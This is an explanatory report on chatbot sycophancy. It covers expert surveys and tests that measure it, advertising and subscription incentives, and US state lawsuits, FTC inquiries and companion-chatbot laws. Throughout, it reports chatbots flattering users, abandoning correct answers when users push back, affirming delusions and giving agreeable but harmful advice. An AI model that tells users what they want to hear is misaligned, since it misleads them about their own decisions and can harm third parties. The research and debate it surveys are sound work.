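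Most sycophancy tests are also short. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9 percent of the others. Because these were real conversations, the difference may partly reflect the topics people were arguing about, but it suggests that testing only first replies could miss much of the problem.

Researchers may test a different version of a model from the one people use, as happened with Llama 4. *Syco-bench*, a public test, addresses this by running models both with and without the standing instructions from the company's website. One of its four parts measures whether a model favours an idea more when the user claims it as her own. Another measures whether the model takes the user's side in an argument with a friend.

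*AI Sycophancy*, by LaMontagne, describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral are testing leading models for two kinds of sycophancy. Numerical sycophancy means moving an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, while verbal sycophancy means flattery and reassurance. For example, if a café owner hopes for 100 customers a day and the evidence points to 60, a chatbot that tells her to expect 80 is showing numerical sycophancy of 20 customers. Praising her ambition would be verbal sycophancy.

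In later stages of the project, the researchers measure how chatbots with different levels of sycophancy affect users' opinions and decisions. The numerical measure works better for forecasts and prices than for questions such as whether to forgive a brother.

### What experts disagree about

Researchers who study sycophancy agree that it is a problem but disagree about what counts as sycophancy. In a survey of 106 experts by Ye and colleagues, 94.3 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts also rated 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

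| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Praises the user without good reason | 1.74 |
| Changes its view of a personal conflict to match the user's | 1.34 |
| Repeats the user's interpretation without giving other views | 1.11 |
| Shows deference through its tone or by avoiding criticism | 0.21 |

Experts gave their highest rating to abandoning a correct answer after the user objects. They also tended to recognise bias towards a user's opinion even when it was subtle, but were much less sure about subtle ways of sparing the user's feelings.

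A tester could classify the slanted café reply as either sycophancy or tact. It selected facts that supported her plan, which most experts would probably call sycophantic, but it also held back criticism that might have upset her, which many might call tactful.

Individual experts disagreed far more than their average ratings suggest. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that all the experts agreed on how to rate each behaviour. Averaging the ratings of all 106 experts raised reliability to 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a panel of three would reach only about 0.40, and reaching 0.90 would take about 40 experts.

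A certificate that called a chatbot "not sycophantic" would therefore depend heavily on who judged it. A company that failed with one small panel might pass with another, and if it could choose its certifier, it could shop for a certificate as bond issuers shop for ratings. Certifiers could avoid much of this by testing narrower claims, such as how often a chatbot abandons correct answers, or how often it fails to mention a serious problem that the user's own figures reveal. People who disagree about whether an omission is sycophantic can still agree that the chatbot never mentioned the savings.

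Warmth would need to be treated separately. Isley and colleagues note that tests of social sycophancy have to judge when validation is justified, for instance by comparing a model's replies with what people say, but people differ too. A grieving widow may need comfort that would be out of place in a review of a business plan, so a certificate that penalised all validation could push companies to make their models colder without making their advice more accurate.

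None of these tests will affect the market much unless customers see the results and care about them. A company's own staff could still use them and refuse to release a model that did badly. Tests with results meant for the public would need to be as independent as the back-checked factory audits in Gujarat.

### What each way of paying rewards

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it tracks how often people return to ChatGPT. The value of a return visit depends on who pays for it.

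| Who pays | What an extra conversation earns directly | How agreeable advice could pay |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber, by the month | Nothing | She enjoys it and renews |
| A software developer, by usage | A fee that rises with length | The developer's own customers come back |
| An employer, for its staff | Nothing, or a usage fee | Staff like using it and the employer renews |
| An advertiser | Another chance to show an ad | She returns more often, or buys what she wanted to buy |

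A flat subscription gives a company the least reason to prolong conversations, because each extra answer adds computing expenses but earns nothing more. But the company still needs customers to renew, and they may renew because they like being told they are right. Usage fees reward length more directly, though a developer who pays by the word will notice if a model's answers are too long.

Business customers may care more about accuracy, at least for work they can check. An employer that buys a chatbot to review contracts will want it to find mistakes, even if the staff who wrote the contracts dislike being corrected. But some businesses buy chatbots to talk to their own customers, whose interests can conflict with those of the business paying for the chatbot. A furniture shop may be happy for its chatbot to assure a man that the sofa he likes will suit his living room, even if it won't,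 because the shop profits from the sale.

Advertising could bring the same conflict into ChatGPT, where OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

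Ads still earn little per person. Ad revenue of a billion dollars a year is about $1 for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users, though many of them may not see ads. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as the ads shown to 240 average users. So for now, OpenAI loses far more money by annoying a subscriber than by annoying a free user.

The way ChatGPT selects ads illustrates the conflict. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model interprets what a user wants over several messages, and an auction then helps decide which ad the user sees. If the woman with the café plan asks about premises, staff and equipment, a seller of espresso machines might bid to show her an ad, but it will make a sale only if she goes ahead with the café.

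OpenAI has said that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Such a rule, like the separation of stock analysts from investment bankers, can stop an advertiser from dictating advice but may not remove the incentive altogether. According to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI is also expanding the tools that measure what ads achieve. If the company compared two versions of ChatGPT partly by their ad revenue, the version that encouraged more people to go ahead with their plans might win, even if no advertiser asked for this and nobody at OpenAI intended it. Leaving ad revenue out of decisions about which model to release would prevent this.

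Anthropic takes a firmer position on engagement in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training. It instructs Claude not to flatter people or try to maximise engagement, and wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. Ye and colleagues observe that Anthropic treats sycophancy mainly as a failure of character, while OpenAI treats it mainly as a failure to give accurate information, and that neither company clearly addresses subtle forms such as selective framing. A written policy can guide training, but outsiders can't tell from it how a company weighs user approval when choosing between two models.

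There seems to be no published evidence that any revenue model makes chatbots more or less sycophantic. Advertising can't explain the sycophancy of the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which came about ten months before the first ads. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared 102 models to look for a trend over time, not for differences between revenue sources. Researchers have also found sycophancy in small open models that anyone can download, so a company doesn't need subscribers or advertisers to produce a sycophantic model.

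As ads spread to new countries, researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after ads arrive in each one, and compare the change with countries where nothing had changed. This comparison would miss any effect of ads on training if OpenAI uses the same model everywhere, because the effect would appear in all countries at once. Differences between the free and paid versions would also be hard to attribute to ads, because the versions may use different models for reasons of cost. The best evidence would come from a company disclosing which measures it had used to choose each model and how the candidates had scored on sycophancy.

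### Choosing a blunter chatbot

Some companies now let users choose a chatbot's personality, and anyone can write an instruction asking for criticism. This suits people who know what they want, since those who find flattery irritating can reduce it without imposing plain answers on people who find them harsh. Raux suggests that people may want different personalities in an AI, just as they choose different friends, but he told LaMontagne that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

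Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling a chatbot not to merely agree cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8 percent. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the phrasing of a user's message also affects how sycophantic the reply is. As its title suggests, "Is this café plan sound?" is less likely to draw a sycophantic reply than "I think this café plan is sound."

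A personality setting may change a chatbot's tone without making it any less agreeable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associate a chatbot's excitement, but not its fawning, with good qualities. A company that listened to its customers might therefore remove the fawning and keep the agreement. A "candid" chatbot that briskly tells a user her plan is sound could mislead her more than a gushing one, because she would have less reason to suspect flattery.

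Customers who choose a warmer personality may get a more sycophantic model. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic. Warmth and sycophancy don't have to go together, since other researchers have found that they can adjust praise and agreement separately inside a model. A company could let customers choose a level of warmth while keeping its standard for agreement fixed, then publish sycophancy scores for each personality to show that it had kept to that standard.

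Settings help people least when they don't think they need them. Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in October 2026, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One deliberately validated their views, one challenged them and the third was an ordinary commercial model. In this rare direct comparison on personal problems, the ordinary chatbot and the validating one had similar effects. People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than those who talked to the challenging one. But those who talked to the challenging one explained their thinking at greater length and felt they had learned more.

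If these results hold more widely, people who never open the settings menu will get something close to the validating version. Many who do open it may also choose validation, including some who would learn more from disagreement. People who believe ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic secret have even less reason to switch to a version that might deny it.

A chatbot's personality setting can harm people who have no say in it. If a man chooses a supportive personality and the chatbot encourages him to cut off his brother, the brother is harmed too. Companies could hold every personality to the same standard of honesty when a user's decision might seriously harm someone else, but they would have to do so against the wishes of some customers.

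## Laws and lawsuits aimed at sycophantic chatbots

Personality settings let companies and their customers decide how agreeable a chatbot's advice is, but since late 2025 governments have tried to influence that decision too. By the end of October 2026, at least ten American states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and California and New York had laws on companion chatbots. Most of these measures aim to protect children, people in a mental health crisis or people who treat a chatbot as a friend. They do much less for adults who ask for a business opinion and are told what they want to hear, like the woman with the café plan.

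### What the states asked for

In December 2025, attorneys general from US states and territories (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They argued that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks and forbid them to sell defective products or deceive consumers. They also called sycophantic output a "dark pattern", a design that impairs people's ability to choose freely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists the signatories.

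The letter contained 16 safeguards, and companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. Those most relevant to commercial incentives asked companies to:

- test models for harmful sycophancy before release, and publish the results
- recall a model if they couldn't stop dangerous sycophantic output
- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to increase revenue
- judge executives and staff on safety, and not just on growth in users or revenue
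- let outside researchers test models before release and publish what they find without the company's approval
- show a permanent warning on the screen where users type.

A recall procedure and a published sycophancy test would have been useful in April 2025. Separating safety from revenue is less certain to work, because a team with no revenue target may still sincerely believe that return visits prove a model is useful. Evidence from financial advice also gives little reason to expect a permanent warning to help much.

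Another safeguard would require companies to train everyone who provides human feedback to recognise sycophancy. This could help with paid raters, but the feedback signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 came from customers clicking a thumbs-up button, and no company can train hundreds of millions of customers.

Some of the safeguards closely match questions that three former federal officials had published that August. *AI Sycophancy: Impacts, Harms & Questions* (Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, 2025) suggested asking companies how they separate revenue from safety decisions and whether they would publish test results. It also suggested asking whether they had run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour, and what happened to growth, retention and paid subscriptions. An answer to this last question would be the best available evidence on whether the market rewards flattery, but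 the attorneys general didn't include the question in their 16 requests.

The letter had no legal force of its own. The attorneys general asked for replies by e-mail and for private meetings, so customers had no public list of commitments to compare. Six of the states that signed the letter have since sued OpenAI. Matthew Platkin, who helped lead the effort as New Jersey's attorney general, has left office and sued OpenAI on behalf of a private client, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

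### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can order companies to hand over the kind of internal evidence the states requested. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the companion app company Character Technologies (FTC, 2025). The agency asked how they make money from engagement, how they turn a user's message into a reply, and how they test for harm before and after release.

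The answers to those questions could reveal a good deal about sycophancy, but the FTC asked about chatbots acting as companions, and mainly about children and teenagers. It also used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. As of June 2026, it had not published its report. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the findings would inform its enforcement strategy, and signalled that the agency would be cautious at first.

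The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. It concerns the risks of AI more generally, not flattery. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported formal demands for information in October 2026.

### Suing over what OpenAI promised

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. According to ArcaMax, Florida alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users to keep them talking, because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to buy a subscription.

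Florida should find it easy to prove that OpenAI tracks return visits, because the company says so. The state will find it harder to prove that flattery increases subscription sales, which no published experiment has tested. It also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which, PPC Land reports, ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure proves little unless we know what people asked, because the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a user has spelled a word correctly, is usually yes.

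The part of Florida's case closest to ordinary advice concerns OpenAI's advertising. The state describes one campaign in which ChatGPT helps a growing family tamale business with pricing and staff problems, and another in which it helps to run a 2,000-acre farm. Florida objects that the advertisements don't tell viewers that ChatGPT can be wrong. A café owner who sees the tamale advertisement and then asks ChatGPT about her business is using it as OpenAI suggested.

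Under consumer protection law, a company is generally liable for claims that were likely to mislead people, even if it did not mean to mislead them. Florida may therefore not have to show that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose, which would be difficult because the company has publicly described what happened in April 2025 as a mistake. But if a court found only that OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability, OpenAI could add a disclaimer and leave the model unchanged. Florida is also seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's business practices, and such an order could require more than a disclaimer.

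On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They present ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Besides harm to children, the suits mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Texas sued on 23 October over harmful advice and a chatbot it called addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

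The states have reason to think such suits can succeed. The October cases followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. But 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023, while only eight sued OpenAI on 14 October, seven of them Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

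OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The argument for industry-wide policies is convenient for a defendant, but it has some merit. If users prefer agreeable chatbots, a court order that made only ChatGPT less agreeable could send some of them to a competitor that flattered them as much as ChatGPT had.

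### Flattery as a design defect

Private plaintiffs argue that sycophancy makes ChatGPT a defective product. The parents of a California teenager who died by suicide filed the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

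California courts have two main tests for defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But as sycophancy becomes better known, it becomes harder to argue that consumers don't expect it.

The second test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Plaintiffs could argue that a less flattering design was available, since OpenAI replaced its April 2025 update with an earlier version in about a day. OpenAI could answer that many customers valued the warmth of its older models and protested when it removed those models. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI could have kept the models warm without making them so agreeable.

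Seven plaintiffs or families asked in November 2025 for a single judge to handle their cases and the Raines' together. One of them was Allan Brooks, the man whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe in his mathematical discovery. Their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists five features that they say created harmful dependency:

- a memory that stores intimate personal details
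- humanlike mannerisms that suggest empathy
- "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions"
- persistent attempts to prolong the conversation
- constant availability, which can displace other people.

Because sycophancy is only one item on this list, a jury could find ChatGPT defective without deciding whether agreeing too much is a defect.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and combined 12 cases. OpenAI supported the plan, while the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases, including any arguments over whether the claims were legally valid, until another judge took charge of them, so his order settled nothing about sycophancy. Four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October, and the organisation behind their suits expects the suits to join the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit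 over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a federal judge in a separate case ruled in April that similar cases in state court were not grounds to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death claim.

These cases could be useful even if the plaintiffs lose, because each side in an American civil suit can demand relevant documents from the other. The petitioners expect to go through terabytes of data. Test results, release records and staff messages may show what OpenAI knew about sycophancy and retention, the question missing from the attorneys general's letter. E-mails exposed Merrill Lynch's analysts in the same way.

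Product liability is a poor fit for most bad advice, however. It mainly covers injury and damage to property, and courts usually refuse to apply it to purely financial losses. If the café fails and its owner loses her savings, she would probably need a different claim, such as deceptive advertising. A man who falls out with his brother after following a chatbot's advice might have no claim at all.

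Medical advice is the main exception, because bad answers can cause physical harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says dangerous advice from ChatGPT, often presented as spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the blood supply to the lungs. If a court accepts his claim, the ruling would apply to ordinary users asking ordinary questions.

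### Rules for companions

Legislators have mostly written new rules for chatbots that imitate a relationship with the user. The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly, but it bans manipulation only when it is serious.

| Measure | Which systems it covers | Main duties or bans |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Systems that simulate a continuing human relationship | A plan for users in crisis, and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human |
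| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | A plan for users in crisis, a notice if people might think the chatbot is human, and reminders for known minors to take breaks |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users | No design that aims at addiction or at replacing social contact, and no "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions |
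| EU AI Act, Article 5, in force since February 2025 | All AI systems | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm |

New York's definition of an AI companion probably excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. To qualify, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

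California's definition is wider because it depends on what a chatbot can do. It exempts systems that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but people use ChatGPT for much more. General-purpose chatbots may therefore fall under the law, but it does not limit how much they agree with users. An earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that duty before passing the bill in September 2025.

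SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. They don't have to wait for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. A user could sue over a missing notice, but not over bad advice that followed a notice.

China's draft rules come closer to addressing the problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed banning certain design goals, such as making users dependent, as well as particular outputs, including manipulation or misleading information that pushes users into unreasonable decisions. Opening an underfunded café could count as such a decision, but the rules would cover only chatbots with enough of a personality and emotional manner. A company might avoid them by making its chatbot sound more like a machine, even if it agreed with users just as often.

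Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers every kind of advice, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide revenue. Suppose the woman lived in France and a chatbot persuaded her that her plan was sound. A regulator would have to show that the system used deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques, that these seriously weakened her ability to make an informed decision, and that she made a choice she would not otherwise have made. It would also have to show that the choice caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Losing her savings might be harm enough. But she was already planning to open the café, so it would be hard to prove that flattery changed her mind.

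The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could lower that threshold. In 2025 the European Commission consulted the public on new consumer rules for dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. A ban on dark patterns might cover chatbot messages that pressure users to stay, but it would less clearly cover agreeable answers, which need no misleading button or hidden option. To cover those, the law would have to treat the content of advice as part of a product's design.

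### Should chatbots owe their users loyalty?

Some legal scholars would rather regulate the relationship between a company and its users than ban particular designs. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies resemble doctors and lawyers in that people trust them with private information and can't easily check what they do with it. He proposed that these companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though weaker ones than a doctor owes a patient.

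Balkin wrote mostly about personal data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog extended the idea to design in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), arguing that companies shouldn't build products that conflict with the interests of people who trust them. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied a similar principle to AI assistants that give advice. They wanted developers to consider from the start whose interests a system serves and to make any conflict of interest clear.

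Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised the best-known objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can clash with those of users. They also argued that, unlike a doctor, a company funded by targeted advertising has a conflict of interest built into its business. A vague promise of loyalty, they added, could distract from stronger remedies such as breaking up dominant companies.

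Balkin replied in 2020 that directors' duties to shareholders don't entitle a company to break the law. If legislators required loyalty to users, directors would have to pursue profit within that limit, as they already do under pollution rules. The objection about shareholders is also weaker for OpenAI, whose main business is now a public benefit corporation. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others the business affects. But users can't sue to enforce that balance, so it doesn't replace a duty of loyalty.

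The objection about advertising is weaker for a chatbot funded by subscriptions, but it has become more relevant to ChatGPT since it began showing ads. Even with a subscription, what a user enjoys can conflict with what serves her interests. A duty of loyalty helps only if courts interpret it as a duty to serve those interests. In everyday speech, a loyal friend is often one who takes your side, and a chatbot loyal in that sense may help a man cut off his brother simply because he wants to. Georgetown Law warns that AI systems acting on users' behalf could become so loyal that they pursue users' goals by illegal or harmful means.

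A court could judge how a chatbot company made its decisions, even though it can't compare two pieces of advice about a café the way it can compare two annuities. It might ask whether the company knew a version was more sycophantic, whether staff objected, and whether managers released it because it increased daily use.

### Testing and outside access

A court or regulator would need access to a company's records to answer those questions. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of how it fixed the April update and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

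The attorneys general asked for outside audits that state and federal regulators could review. They didn't say who should choose or pay the auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the AI companies shouldn't. The audits would also need to cover records of A/B tests and release decisions, because auditing the model's answers can measure sycophancy but not whether the company profits from it.

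### Is agreement protected speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it difficult to regulate chatbots' answers directly. Courts are highly suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a statute that barred chatbots from agreeing too readily with users would be such a law.

Courts haven't resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies proceed and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. The issue has come up again in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI,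 according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Some measures avoid most of the First Amendment problem. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so states can punish a company for overstating its chatbot's reliability without regulating any answer. Requiring companies to publish sycophancy scores would also leave the answers unregulated. A limit on using users' approval as a training signal is harder to classify. Supporters could call it a product design rule, while a company could reply that it decides what its chatbot will say through training, much as an editor decides what a newspaper will print.

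Another answer, from Balkin, is that governments can regulate what professionals say to clients more strictly than what people say in public. For example, a lawyer can't defend bad legal advice as free speech. But in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, so his argument is less secure than when he proposed it.

Letting officials judge answers also carries a practical risk. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the proposal as being about political bias. A rule against slanted answers could reduce sycophancy, but it could also let whichever party holds power decide which political answers are slanted.

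### Definitions, adult choice and small companies

The definitions in the attorneys general's letter are too broad. They define sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval and give "validating doubts" as one example, but a chatbot that tells the café owner she is right to doubt her plan is both validating a doubt and giving her good advice. They define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would include a wrong date for the Battle of Hastings. Because experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy, companies would find it easier to comply with a law that required specific tests than with a general ban.

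Better drafting does less to answer the charge of paternalism. An adult who knows a chatbot is flattering her, and likes it, may reasonably ask why the government should interfere. This probably helps explain why so many of the new rules concern minors, whom the law already protects from their own choices. The objection is weaker if the adult doesn't know about the flattery, or if a company has told her the advice is reliable, and it doesn't apply to harm to other people. A law could leave adults free to choose a flattering chatbot while requiring companies to make a less sycophantic version the default.

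Compliance could also take a far larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. A $300,000 outside audit, for example, would cost 0.001 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $30 billion, but 10 percent for one earning $3 million. Expensive rules could therefore protect the largest companies from new competitors, including any that hoped to win customers with more candid advice.

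Lawmakers could apply the most expensive duties only to services above a certain size. China's draft would require a safety assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. But a small companion app can do serious harm to the few people who depend on it, and the attorneys general sent their letter to small companies such as Nomi AI as well as to Google. Lawmakers could also require whoever trains the underlying model to test it for sycophancy. Many small companies rent a model from a larger one and can change its instructions but not its training, so they would have to test only what they had changed.
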